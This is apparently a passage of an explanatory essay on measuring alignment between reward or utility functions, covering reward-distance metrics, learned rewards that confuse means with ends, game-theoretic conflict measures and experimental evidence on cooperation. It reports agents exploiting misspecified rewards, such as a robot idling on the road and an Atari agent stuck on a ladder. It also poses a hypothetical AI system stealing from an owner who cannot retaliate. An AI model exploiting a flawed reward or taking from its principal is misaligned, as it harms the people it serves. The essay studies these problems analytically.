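Rescaling matters even more than shaping here, although the random reward functions had very different scales by design. Changing the norm to add up absolute differences instead of squared ones raises STARC's correlation to 0.873. A version of DARD reaches 0.861, which is higher than STARC's figure in the table. The highest correlation, 0.876, comes from a distance that removes shaping but not the other irrelevant difference, so it isn't a STARC distance. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because the pairs come from 192 environments and 3,072 independent draws, with 16 intermediate steps from each draw.

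In larger tasks, we can only estimate the distance from samples. *STARC* does this for a simulated robot arm. True distances range from 0 for equivalent reward functions to 2 for opposite ones. A shaped copy of the true reward function, which should be at 0, had an estimated distance of 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a version with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward function, and 1.71 for the exact opposite. These estimates are in the right order, but 0.90 would correspond to an angle of 53°, the same as between the principal and the agent with four outcomes. Estimates this noisy can rank candidate reward functions but can't show that any of them is safe to optimise.

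### Means mistaken for ends

Suppose Alice's AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. In the first case, the assistant should cook more vegetables, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies what happens when a learned reward function slightly confuses means with ends.

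Marklund and colleagues' main example has three states and works much like the delivery robot with new numbers. The reward is 100 for a delivery, −1 for each step on the road, and 0 at the depot. When the robot tries to leave the depot, it succeeds only 1% of the time, for example because orders are rare. They judge policies by their average reward per step. The best policy is to deliver whenever possible, which averages 0.97. The worst is to get onto the road and stay there, which averages −1.

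Now suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it gives a reward of 5 for each step the robot spends on the road. Each delivery gives 100, but the robot then waits about 100 steps for the next order, so delivering averages only 1.03 per step. A robot that optimises this reward function will stay on the road forever, which is the worst thing it could do.

This error is a natural one. Being on the road is valuable because the customer is one step away. If we give the depot a value of 0, the total future reward that each state leads to (relative to the average) makes the road worth 97.1 and the customer 99.0. Marklund and colleagues describe the confusion as a mixture:

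learned reward = (1 − *β*) × true reward + *β* × value

In this example, a *β* of 6% gives the road a reward of about 5, and any *β* above about 2% keeps the robot there. The paper proves that, for any fixed *β* above zero, the result is the worst possible average if the final reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

Potential shaping also rewards progress, but it does no harm because it rewards a gain in potential and penalizes a loss. An agent that goes back and forth therefore gains no reward overall. The mixture, by contrast, repeatedly rewards the agent for being in a promising state. In a 1998 experiment that Marklund and colleagues cite, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to a goal, and it learned to ride in circles around the goal.

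The result may seem to contradict the soundness of STARC distances. The true and learned rewards for the three states, (0, −1, 100) and (0, 5, 100), have a correlation of 0.999 and an angle of 3° between them. Their EPIC distance with uniform coverage is about 0.03, the same as the distance between the true reward function and the best learned one in the maze.

But the two are far apart once we canonicalise them. STARC's theorems cover discounted returns, so we use a discount of 0.99, which leaves the best policy under each reward function unchanged. With "always stay" as the fixed policy, the true reward for driving from the road to the customer becomes 198, because the robot avoids an endless series of small penalties. Under the learned reward function, it becomes −396, because the robot gives up an endless series of small rewards. The only other non-zero entries, for leaving the depot,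 are tiny, so the angle between the two canonicalised reward functions is almost 180°. If the fixed policy instead picks actions at random, the angle is about 160°.

The guarantee holds because the difference between the two reward functions is small only in the raw numbers. Both functions give 100 for a delivery, but the robot can spend at most about 1% of its time with the customer. It can spend nearly all of its time on the road, where the functions differ.

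Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and the states leading to them are easy to revisit but have low rewards. They prove their theorem only for the three-state example and acknowledge that real learned reward functions are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. There is at least one case outside a toy model, from 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to cross a ladder to get a key, but it stayed at the top rung indefinitely.

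The confusion can come from a common way of learning rewards from people, in which a person sees two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The learning method assumes that the difference in total reward *within* the clips determines the probability of each choice. But people also care about where a clip ends, and would probably prefer one that ends with the robot about to reach a customer. If they judge each clip by the reward within it plus the value of its final state, and the clips are single steps from the same state, then with unlimited data the method learns the value function plus a constant (*β* = 100%). With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

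A developer in this position usually can't compute the STARC distance to the true reward function, because the reward function had to be learned when nobody could write the true one down. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward functions learned by different techniques or from different data, and placing more trust in a large cluster of similar ones. This could expose random errors or a faulty algorithm. But if every method relies on people's choices between clips and makes the same wrong assumption about those choices, the learned functions may all reward the robot for parking on the road.

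## Measures of conflict in a game's payoffs

In a game, unlike in the delivery task where only the robot acts, both players act, and the payoff table contains their two utility functions over the same outcomes. Researchers in economics, psychology and political science have proposed ways to calculate from this table how much the players' interests conflict. We can compare these measures on the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, whose payoffs have standard names: the temptation to defect against a cooperator (*T* = 5), the reward for mutual cooperation (*R* = 3), the punishment for mutual defection (*P* = 1) and the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector (*S* = 0).

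### Game harmony

*Game Harmony* (Zizzo, 2000) proposed using the correlation between the players' payoffs. For example, if one player's payoffs over a game's four outcomes are (3, 0, 5, 1) and the other's are (3, 5, 0, 1), the correlation is −10.25/14.75, or −0.69. This corresponds to an angle of 134° between the two payoff vectors after subtracting each player's mean payoff. The calculation weights all four outcomes equally, which matters later.

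Zizzo includes outcomes that rational players would never reach because equilibrium payoffs can hide a conflict. In the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 1, so someone who looked only at that outcome would see no disharmony.

For two players, harmony runs from −1 in constant-sum games to 1 in common-interest games. Zizzo (2003) observes in *Harmony of Games in Normal Form* that most games fall between these extremes. Like any correlation, harmony doesn't depend on the scale of either player's payoffs. Zizzo (2004) proves in *Positive Harmony Transformations and Equilibrium Selection in Two-Player Games* that copying the whole payoff table also leaves it unchanged.

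However, copying a single strategy does change the result. If the row player has two identical ways to defect, harmony rises slightly, from −0.69 to −0.66. With more copies, though, it falls toward −1, although nobody's real options have changed. To avoid this, Zizzo merges equivalent strategies before calculating anything.

With more than two players, Zizzo averages the correlations over all pairs. This average may not reach −1 even when the conflict is total, because three people can't all be exact opposites of one another. For example, if three heirs are in a dispute that will leave one of them with the whole estate, each pair has a correlation of −0.5, so the average is also −0.5.

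Zizzo also considered borrowing measures of income inequality. This method divides each player's payoffs by that player's total, calculates how unequal the players' shares are in each outcome, and averages over outcomes. With a version of the Gini index that runs from 0 (equal) to 1, the prisoner's dilemma scores 0.5. But adding 10 to every payoff lowers the score to 0.1, a problem the correlation doesn't have.

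### Who affects whom

The psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut proposed an "index of correspondence" in 1978, which Zizzo describes as related to game harmony but less simple and less general. Their theory of interdependence separates the effects of a player's own choice, the partner's choice, and the combination of the two. Here are the average effects in the prisoner's dilemma:

| Change | Effect on row player | Effect on column player |
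|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates instead of defecting | −1.5 | +3.5 |
| Column player cooperates instead of defecting | +3.5 | −1.5 |
| The players make the same choice instead of different ones | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The conflict comes from the first two rows, because each player's cooperation lowers that player's own payoff and raises the other's. We can calculate an index of correspondence from the table by multiplying the two effects in each row, adding up the products, doubling the total and dividing by the sum of all six squared effects. This gives 2 × (−10.25)/29.5, or −0.69 again.

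This index matches game harmony here because the two players' payoffs have equal variance. Multiplying the column player's payoffs by ten changes the index to −0.14 but leaves harmony at −0.69. The index therefore makes sense for payoffs in a shared unit such as money, but not for utilities on arbitrary scales.

### The size of the temptation

The psychologist Anatol Rapoport and his co-author Albert Chammah studied the prisoner's dilemma in the 1960s and wanted to know how the payoffs affect cooperation. Their index is

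*K* = (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *S*) = (3 − 1)/(5 − 0) = 0.4

The numerator is what each player gains if both cooperate instead of both defecting. The denominator is the difference between the payoff for exploiting the other player and the payoff for being exploited. In a prisoner's dilemma, *K* is always between 0 and 1, and a higher value means a milder dilemma.

A rule for choosing between cooperation and defection uses the same two differences. Fischer and Savranevski (2023), in *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*, consider a player who thinks the other will make the same choice with probability *p*. Cooperating is then worth 3*p*, and defecting is worth *p* + 5(1 − *p*). Cooperation has the higher value if *p* is above 5/7, or 71%. In general, the threshold is

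(*T* − *S*)/(*T* − *S* + *R* − *P*) = 1/(1 + *K*)

so a milder dilemma requires less confidence that the other player is similar. This reasoning treats one's own choice as evidence about the other player's. If the two choices are independent, defecting is still better.

*K* is also closely related to game harmony. In a prisoner's dilemma where *R* + *P* = *T* + *S*, harmony equals (*K*² − 1)/(*K*² + 1). In our example, *R* + *P* is 4 and *T* + *S* is 5, so the formula gives −0.72, slightly different from the actual harmony of −0.69. Harmony is negative in every symmetric prisoner's dilemma and approaches 0 as *K* approaches 1.

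### Demands that can't both be met

In 1970, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a measure of conflict of interest based on bargaining. *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria* (Hausken, 2007) explains it using a no-agreement point, which is what the players get if they fail to settle. On a graph of the two players' payoffs, this point and the point where both would get their best payoffs are opposite corners of a rectangle. Axelrod's measure is the share of the rectangle's area that represents payoffs the two players cannot achieve together.

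Suppose two firms each want the industry to adopt their own technical standard. The payoffs are (4, 3) under the first firm's standard, (3, 4) under the second's, and (1, 2) if they can't agree. The rectangle is 3 wide and 2 high. The firms can't both get more than 3, so a 1 × 1 square in the corner is infeasible, and the conflict is 1/6. Writing *a* for the first firm's preferred agreement, *b* for the second's and *t* for no agreement, Hausken's formula is

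*c* = (*a*₁ − *b*₁)(*b*₂ − *a*₂) / [(*a*₁ − *t*₁)(*b*₂ − *t*₂)]

The prisoner's dilemma needs a slightly different calculation because it has only one equilibrium. If we take mutual defection as the no-agreement point, the rectangle runs from (1, 1) to (5, 5) and has an area of 16. Mutual cooperation makes a 2 × 2 corner of this rectangle feasible, so the conflict of interest is 12/16, or 0.75.

Other reasonable assumptions give different results. If the players can make binding agreements to randomise between outcomes, more of the rectangle is feasible and the conflict falls to 0.58. If we also rule out any demand that would leave the other player worse off than with no agreement, the most either player can get is 4.33, and the conflict falls to 0.40.

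The measures can disagree about which of two games has more conflict. In this table, the rank correlation is Spearman's, which replaces each payoff with its rank, and the conflict of interest uses the rectangle without randomisation:

| Payoffs (*T*, *R*, *P*, *S*) | Rank correlation | Game harmony | *K* | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | −0.8 | −0.69 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 10, 9, 1, 0 | −0.8 | −0.22 | 0.8 | 0.21 |
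| 50, 1, −1, −50 | −0.8 | −0.999 | 0.02 | 0.998 |
| 5, 3, 1, −20 | −0.8 | −0.54 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

Every prisoner's dilemma has the same rank correlation, so it can't tell a mild dilemma from a severe one. The other three measures agree about the first three games. The third is the one that drew the least cooperation of the seven Rapoport and Chammah tested, according to *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*

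The last game is the same as the first except for a much worse sucker's payoff. Its *K* is far lower, because cooperating has become very risky. But its harmony is higher, because exploitation now destroys so much value that the players share more of an interest in avoiding it. Axelrod's measure doesn't change, because the −20 lies outside the rectangle. *K* seems the most sensible of the three for predicting whether a cautious player will cooperate.

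Hausken objects that Axelrod's measure describes what the players want but ignores their strategic position. If the second firm would get 3 instead of 2 without an agreement, Axelrod's measure doubles to 1/3. But the second firm now loses nothing by holding out for its own standard instead of accepting the other firm's. The first firm can see this, so it should give in, and there will be no fight.

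Hausken therefore wants a measure that grows with the product of four gaps. Two of the gaps are what each firm gains from getting its own standard rather than the other's, and the other two are what each loses if they reach no agreement rather than adopt the other's standard. The product falls from 2 to 0 when the second firm's no-agreement payoff rises. Hausken is measuring how likely the players are to clash, not how far apart their interests are.

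He also points out that Axelrod's result can depend heavily on payoffs that neither player can realistically get. His example starts with the same payoffs as the two firms' game, then adds strategies that raise the players' best conceivable payoffs to 6 and 5. The conflict rises from 1/6 to 2/3, although the equilibria don't change.

### A common part and a zero-sum part

One can also split the game itself in two. For payoffs *u* and *v*, the common part gives both players (*u* + *v*)/2. The zero-sum part gives the first player (*u* − *v*)/2 and the second the negative of that. Adding the parts together restores the original payoffs, and no other split into a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game does so. For the prisoner's dilemma, the parts are:

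| Row player, column player | Payoffs | Common part | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the common part alone, each player gains 0.5 by cooperating if the other cooperates and 1.5 if the other defects. In the zero-sum part, each gains 2.5 by defecting, whatever the other does. The gain from defecting is larger in both cases, so both players defect.

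The split also gives another interpretation of the correlation. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 2.25 in the common part and 12.5 in the zero-sum part, which are 15% and 85% of the total. The difference between these shares is −0.69, which is the game's harmony. If the players' payoffs have equal variance, it is always true that

correlation = common part's share of the variance − zero-sum part's share

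If the variances differ, we first have to rescale the payoffs to make them equal.

Zizzo uses a similar idea to study players who care about each other, where each player adds *β* times the other's payoff to their own. This multiplies the common part by 1 + *β* and the zero-sum part by 1 − *β*, so harmony rises. Zizzo proves that, for a large enough *β*, the outcome with the highest total payoff is a Nash equilibrium. In our prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at a *β* of 2/3, where harmony is 0.64, rather than at the point where harmony crosses zero. At a *β* of 1/2, harmony is already positive, at 0.24, but a player still gains by defecting against a cooperator (5 instead of 4.5).

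### What a fair agreement would pay

In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) use the split to decide what two players should each get if they can sign binding contracts and pay each other. In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If they choose the same place, they share the customers equally.

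| First vendor, second vendor | Profits |
|---|---|
| Airport, airport | $120, $40 |
| Airport, beach | $240, $200 |
| Beach, airport | $600, $80 |
| Beach, beach | $300, $100 |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach and make $400 in total. They could make $680 if the second vendor went to the airport, but that vendor would get only $80.

To find a fair division, Kalai and Kalai take the best outcome of the common part, which gives each vendor $340. In the zero-sum part, the first vendor can guarantee a gain of $100 by going to the beach, and the second can prevent any larger gain by going there too. Adding the two parts gives the first vendor $440 and the second $240. They can achieve this if the second goes to the airport and the first pays $160 in compensation.

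Kalai and Kalai call the result the "coco value", for cooperative-competitive. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 3 for each player. They show that it is the only solution satisfying five conditions. One is that adding a strategy equivalent to a mixture of existing ones doesn't change the value. Game harmony fails this condition, as the example of the copied defection showed. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, add that the main earlier solutions, by John Nash, Howard Raiffa and others, all give the same answer in this setting.

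Adding the vendors' profits makes sense because both are in dollars, and Kalai and Kalai assume that the players are risk-neutral and can make side payments. But for ordinary utilities, changing the unit of one player's utility would change both parts of the game and therefore the division.

A game can also be split based only on each player's incentive to switch strategies. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) describes a decomposition into a potential game, in which interests are aligned, and a harmonic game, in which they are opposed. In a potential game, whenever a player switches strategies, the change in a single function shared by all players equals that player's gain. For the prisoner's dilemma, such a function is 0 if both cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both do.

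The prisoner's dilemma is therefore a pure potential game, with no opposed interests under this decomposition. In contrast, matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't, is purely harmonic. The potential function for the prisoner's dilemma leaves out the harm that a defector does to the other player, and that harm is why most people would call the game a conflict. The decomposition helps predict how players will adjust their strategies, but it would be a misleading measure of whether they want the same outcomes.

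### Interests or conduct?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, started the LessWrong thread on player alignment in 2021. When a commenter suggested using the correlation between payoffs as a measure, Turner agreed that it had some desirable properties but raised three objections.

The first was that correlation is symmetric between the players. This could matter for two neighbours, Alice and Bob. Alice can play loud music, which she enjoys and Bob hates. Bob can grow roses by the fence, which they both enjoy. If each of these effects is worth 1 or −1, the correlation is 0. But Bob helps Alice when he pursues his own interests, while Alice harms Bob when she pursues hers, and no single number for the pair can express this difference.

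Turner also objected that the correlation ignores how people play. The correlation would be the same for a helpful partner and a spiteful one if their payoffs were identical.

His third objection was that the correlation gives equal weight to outcomes that nobody would choose. He gave this game as an example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Bottom | −0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

The row player always does better with Top, and the column player with Right, so they should end up at (2, 2), the best outcome for both. Turner worried that a zero-sum outcome like the one at the bottom left could determine the correlation. In this game it doesn't, because both players like that outcome least, and the correlation is 0.93. But the objection is sound, because changing the bottom-left payoffs to −5 and 5 lowers the correlation to −0.92, even though the row player still never chooses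 Bottom and the column player should therefore still choose Right.

One response is to remove such strategies first, as *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) does before using a rank correlation to measure the conflict between two debaters. In the modified game, removing Bottom leaves only (1, 1) and (2, 2), which have a correlation of 1. But in the prisoner's dilemma, the same step removes cooperation and leaves only mutual defection, so the correlation is undefined.

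Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, proposed a different measure in the thread. It holds player A's strategy fixed and compares what B's strategy gives A with the worst and best that B could have given:

alignment of B with A = (what A gets − worst B could give A) / (best B could give A − worst B could give A)

At mutual cooperation, A gets 3. B could have given A anything from 0 to 3, so B's alignment is (3 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 1. At mutual defection, A gets 1 but would have got 5 if B had cooperated, so B's alignment is (1 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0. If B randomises, the alignment is the probability that B cooperates.

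The measure deals with all three objections. When Alice plays music and Bob grows roses, Bob's alignment with Alice is 1, and Alice's alignment with Bob is 0. The result depends on what the players do, and far-fetched outcomes affect it only if B could bring them about given A's strategy. Turner thought Kosoy had solved his problem, barring unforeseen complications.

The formula doesn't include B's own payoffs, so B can be perfectly aligned with A even in a zero-sum game, by sacrificing everything for A's benefit. Turner considered this a strength, but other commenters found it confusing. If B deliberately acts against its utility function, it is hard to say what makes that function B's. B might make mistakes, but if it reliably chooses the worst option for itself, its preferences probably differ from the ones in the table.

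Another contributor gave an example in which behavior changes but preferences don't. Suppose an AI system can steal from its owner, gaining 2 and costing the owner 10. The owner can't retaliate, so the system steals. If the owner becomes equally powerful and can steal back, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would cooperate under some theories of rational choice. The system's alignment on Kosoy's measure would then rise from 0 to 1, although it would still like taking the owner's things just as much.

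The contributor argued against including a player's decision theory in a measure of alignment, and the example seems decisive if we want to know what the system would do with more power. If we only want to know how well it treats its owner today, Kosoy's measure gives the right answer.

The formula can still exaggerate small differences. If B can give A only 99 or 100 and chooses 99, B's alignment is 0, the same as if B had caused a disaster. If B can't affect A at all, the formula divides zero by zero, and Turner suggested setting the alignment to 1. The formula also divides zero by zero at the equilibrium of matching pennies, where A chooses heads or tails with equal probability, so B's choice doesn't affect A's expected payoff. Kosoy's solution for that case was to let B choose after seeing A's strategy.

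Jacob Stavrianos, who worked on the question under Turner's supervision, set out some criteria for a good measure. It should be highest for common-payoff games and lowest for constant-sum ones, and it should not change under positive affine transformations, ideally even when they are applied to each player's payoffs separately. He also distinguished global measures, which depend only on the game, from local ones, which also depend on the players' strategies. A local measure becomes global with the addition of a rule for choosing the strategies, such as assuming an equilibrium.

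The correlation is a global measure that meets both criteria, except when a player is indifferent between all outcomes. Kosoy's measure is local and isn't affected by rescaling, but it can be 1 in a zero-sum game if B is selfless and 0 in a common-payoff game if B plays badly. Assuming that B does what is best for B, given A's strategy, removes both exceptions as long as B can affect A's payoff, but B's interests then determine the result again.

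Stavrianos's own candidate measure subtracts the highest total payoff in any one outcome from the total if every player could have their favourite outcome at once. In the prisoner's dilemma, these totals are 6 and 10, so the shortfall is 4. The shortfall is zero whenever some outcome is everybody's favourite, however much they disagree about the rest. It also grows tenfold if we multiply all the payoffs by ten, so it doesn't meet the stricter version of his second criterion. Like Axelrod's measure, it is sensitive to implausible outcomes, as Stavrianos acknowledged. If we add two far-fetched outcomes, one for each player, in which that player wins 1,000 and the other gets nothing, the shortfall goes from 4 to 1,000.

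## Evidence from experiments with people and from states

Game harmony, the correlation between two players' payoffs, is easy to test on people because an experimenter can set the payoffs and count how often people cooperate. The economists Daniel Zizzo and Jonathan Tan did this in the early 2000s, and others have since studied related measures on thousands of people. Political scientists can't set or directly observe states' payoffs, so they infer how similar two states' preferences are from their alliances and votes.

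### Harmony and average cooperation

*Game harmony as a predictor of cooperation in 2 x 2 games* (2002) tested well-known games, including the prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game, three trust games, the stag hunt (where cooperating is best if the other player does too) and chicken (where both do worst if neither gives way). Simple harmony measures explained at least two thirds of the variance in the games' average cooperation rates.

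Zizzo and Tan also used games with random payoffs. No strategy in these games is labelled "cooperate", so researchers have to decide which outcome counts as cooperative, such as the one with the highest total payoff. Zizzo reports correlations between harmony and average cooperation of 0.56 to 0.96, depending on that definition and on the games. The correlations were above 0.8 in the well-known games and above 0.55 in the random ones. In ten games (eight of them random) with three strategies per player, they were 0.58 to 0.63.

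These correlations are uncertain because each game supplies only one data point. With seven games, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.97. With ten games, a correlation of 0.63 is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test. Zizzo and Tan (2007), in *Perceived harmony, similarity and cooperation in 2 × 2 games*, analysed data from Oxford and Frankfurt (Oder). When they separated the results by experiment, country and what players had already learned, their regressions explained around half of the variance in average cooperation.

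Self-interest may also explain part of the correlation. In a very harmonious game, the cooperative choice is often the one that earns a player the most money, so people may cooperate more for that reason alone. This explanation doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always earns a player more.

### Which payoffs matter in a prisoner's dilemma

*Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) combined 96 prisoner's dilemma studies, with more than 3,500 participants in total. In games played once, cooperation depended mostly on risk, which is how much a player loses by cooperating with a defector. In games repeated a fixed number of times, it depended mostly on temptation, which is how much a player gains by defecting against a cooperator.

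*The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that the first result depends on which games are included. Some of Mengel's 73 one-shot games weren't strict prisoner's dilemmas, and in others the players would earn more in total if one exploited the other than if both cooperated. With only the 36 remaining games, the estimated effect of risk fell by more than four fifths and was no longer significant. The studies also differed in instructions and procedures, which could affect cooperation.

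Gächter and colleagues therefore designed eight games that independently varied risk, (*P* − *S*)/*P*; temptation, (*T* − *R*)/*T*; and the efficiency of cooperation, (*R* − *P*)/*R*, where the letters stand for the usual payoffs. In one experiment, 162 Nottingham students and 160 online workers each played all eight games without learning the results until the end. Cooperation rose with efficiency and fell with temptation, but risk had no clear effect. In another experiment, 1,609 online workers played one game each, and only efficiency had a significant effect.

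When Gächter and colleagues lowered the sucker's payoff from 90 to 20 in their mildest game, cooperation fell from 49% to 45% among the students and rose from 61% to 64% among the workers who played once. These results count against the earlier suggestion that a very bad sucker's payoff should discourage cooperation, though a much larger loss might still do so.

Gächter and colleagues didn't test game harmony, but we can calculate it from their payoffs, along with Rapoport's *K*, and compare both with the cooperation rates:

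| Sample | Correlation of harmony with average cooperation | Correlation of *K* with average cooperation | Share of variance in individual choices that lies between games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, eight games each | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2% |
| Online workers, eight games each | 0.75 | 0.68 | 2% |
| Online workers, one game each | 0.65 | 0.75 | 1% |

Both measures predict the averages well, even though defecting pays more in every game. But they predict individual choices poorly, as the last column shows. Even a measure that predicted all eight averages perfectly would explain only 1% to 2% of the variance in individual choices, because people facing the same payoffs choose differently. A quarter of the students defected in every game and 8% cooperated in every game. In every game, fewer than half of the students cooperated, so the best guess about a single student was "defect" regardless of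 the game's harmony.

### What people expect of each other

A player's expectation of what the other will do is a better guide to that player's choice. In the experiment where each participant played eight games, Gächter and colleagues found that cooperating correlated with expecting cooperation at 0.48 among students and 0.41 among workers.

In *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation*, Balliet and Van Lange (2012) analysed 212 correlations between trust and cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas and similar games. The average correlation between expecting cooperation and cooperating was 0.58. For general trust in other people, measured by questionnaires, the correlation with cooperation was 0.26. The correlation for expectations was 0.60 between individuals and 0.43 between groups.

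They used *K* to measure conflict of interest, with a lower *K* meaning more conflict. Expectations had a correlation with cooperation of 0.65 in studies where *K* was 0.33, and 0.45 where *K* was 0.50. The correlation still varied with *K* after they controlled for year of publication, group size, payment and other differences between studies. They argue that when selfishness is very tempting, people cooperate only if they believe the other person means well. If so, a measure based only on payoffs leaves out people's expectations, which matter most to cooperation when conflict is greatest.

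However, these correlations don't establish that expectations cause cooperation. People who have decided to cooperate may assume that others are like them, or may report a hopeful expectation to justify their choice. The correlation was about the same whether researchers asked about expectations before or after the choice, which makes justification a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out that people assume others are like them.

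### Conflict in daily life

Most of this research uses games that experimenters chose because they contain a conflict. In *Interdependence and Cooperation in Daily Life*, Columbus, Molho and colleagues (2020) instead asked 139 romantic couples to describe situations with their partner several times a day for a week. For each situation, people rated their agreement with statements such as "Our preferred outcomes in this situation are conflicting" and how much each partner's behaviour had helped or harmed the other.

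Only 7% of the 6,766 situations that couples reported scored above the middle of the scale for conflict. In a second study, 284 people reported on situations with anyone they met, and they also described mostly compatible interests. Van Lange and Columbus (2021) reach a similar conclusion about encounters with strangers.

When one partner saw more conflict in a situation, the other partner reported less cooperation from them. The association was small, with one standard deviation more perceived conflict corresponding to 0.13 standard deviations less cooperation. Because the two measures came from different people, one person's negative outlook can't explain the whole result. The direction of cause is still unclear, since someone who has just refused to cooperate may be more inclined to remember a conflict of interest.

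Perceived conflict also differs from conflict in the payoffs. When two partners rated the same situation, their ratings of conflict correlated at only 0.30. Some of the difference may come from the partners themselves, since Columbus and Molho note in *Subjective interdependence and prosocial behaviour* that stable individual differences influence these perceptions.

### When people give up money to get ahead

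Around 1960, the psychologists Alvin Scodel and J. Sayer Minas and their colleagues ran an experiment in which the payoffs gave people no reason to defect. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* (2026) describes the game, which they called H4:

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Row player defects | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player earns 1 more by cooperating, whatever the other does, and mutual cooperation is the best outcome for both. The game's harmony is 0.6, the same as the correlation between the principal and agent in the running example. Yet at least one player defected in 72% of plays. If the players chose independently and were equally likely to defect, each defected about 47% of the time.

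Scodel, Minas and their colleagues concluded that people were partly trying to maximise the difference between their own payoff and their partner's. A player who defects against a cooperator loses 1, but the partner loses 3, so the defector ends up 2 ahead. If each player's utility is their own money minus *b* times the other's, defecting is better whenever *b* is above 1/3. If *b* is exactly 1/3 for both players, the harmony of their utilities is 0, although the harmony of the money payoffs is still 0.6. If *b* is 1 for both, the game is zero-sum.

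Some players may instead have wanted only to avoid falling behind. They would still cooperate with a cooperator, since 4 each is better than 3 and leaves neither player behind, but might defect if they expected the other to defect. Others may have misunderstood the game. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* acknowledges that early laboratories didn't routinely check comprehension, so we can't infer from the 72% how common spite was.

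In every experiment described here, the experimenters control money, but a utility function describes everything a person cares about in the outcome, including fairness, guilt and winning. A test of game harmony therefore tests both a measure of conflict and the assumption that people want money for themselves. If the prediction fails, either could be wrong. Gächter and colleagues say that they make no claim about how their payoffs relate to utility.

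Harmony's successful predictions are also hard to interpret. If the payoffs in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma were the players' true utilities and their choices were independent, expected-utility maximisers would all defect, however mild the dilemma. Harmony correlates with cooperation because many people have motives besides these payoffs or reason differently. Harmony needs no information about people's social preferences or beliefs, which Zizzo and Tan present as an advantage. This is an advantage for forecasting average behaviour, but it means the experiments don't validate harmony as a measure of similarity between utility functions.

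### Measuring similarity between states

Political scientists have had a similar argument about treaties. In the 1980s and 1990s, liberal theorists expected states to accept agreements that benefited both sides, and realists replied that states also care about who benefits more. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* gives the example of a 1994 agreement under which North Korea would freeze its plutonium facilities in return for fuel oil, two reactors and better relations. The agreement collapsed, and in 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. A concern with relative position could explain this, but so could each government's doubt that the other would keep its promises.

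In 1975, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita proposed comparing states' alliances to measure similarity across many pairs of states. The method lists each state's commitment to every other state, scored 0 for no alliance, 1 for an entente, 2 for a neutrality or non-aggression pact, and 3 for a defence pact. The similarity of two states is the correlation between their lists, calculated with tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties.

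Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter (1999), in *Tau-b or Not Tau-b*, objected that this compares the order of commitments and not the commitments themselves. If one state's list is (0, 0, 1, 1) and another's is (0, 0, 3, 3), tau-b is 1, although the first state has promised only to consult its partners and the second has promised to fight for them. Their alternative, *S*, adds up the differences:

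*S* = 1 − 2 × Σ *w*ₖ|*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ| / (*d* × Σ *w*ₖ)

Here *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the two states' commitments to state *k*, *w*ₖ is that state's weight, and *d* is the largest possible difference. Like tau-b, *S* ranges from −1 to 1. With equal weights, *S* is 0.33 for the two lists above.

But most states have no alliance with most others, and *S* counts two states as agreeing about a third when neither is allied with it. Suppose there are 100 other states, and two rivals each have defence pacts with five of them, with no ally in common. The rivals' alliances differ for only ten of the 100 states, so *S* is 0.8. Adding another 100 states with which neither is allied would raise it to 0.9.

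Frank Häge (2011), in *Choice or Circumstance?*, recommended correcting for the agreement one would expect by chance:

corrected similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The rivals agree on 90% of states. If each had picked its five allies at random, they would agree on 90.5% on average, so their similarity corrected for chance is −0.05. The Pearson correlation between their lists is also −0.05 because, unlike *S*, it subtracts each list's mean first.

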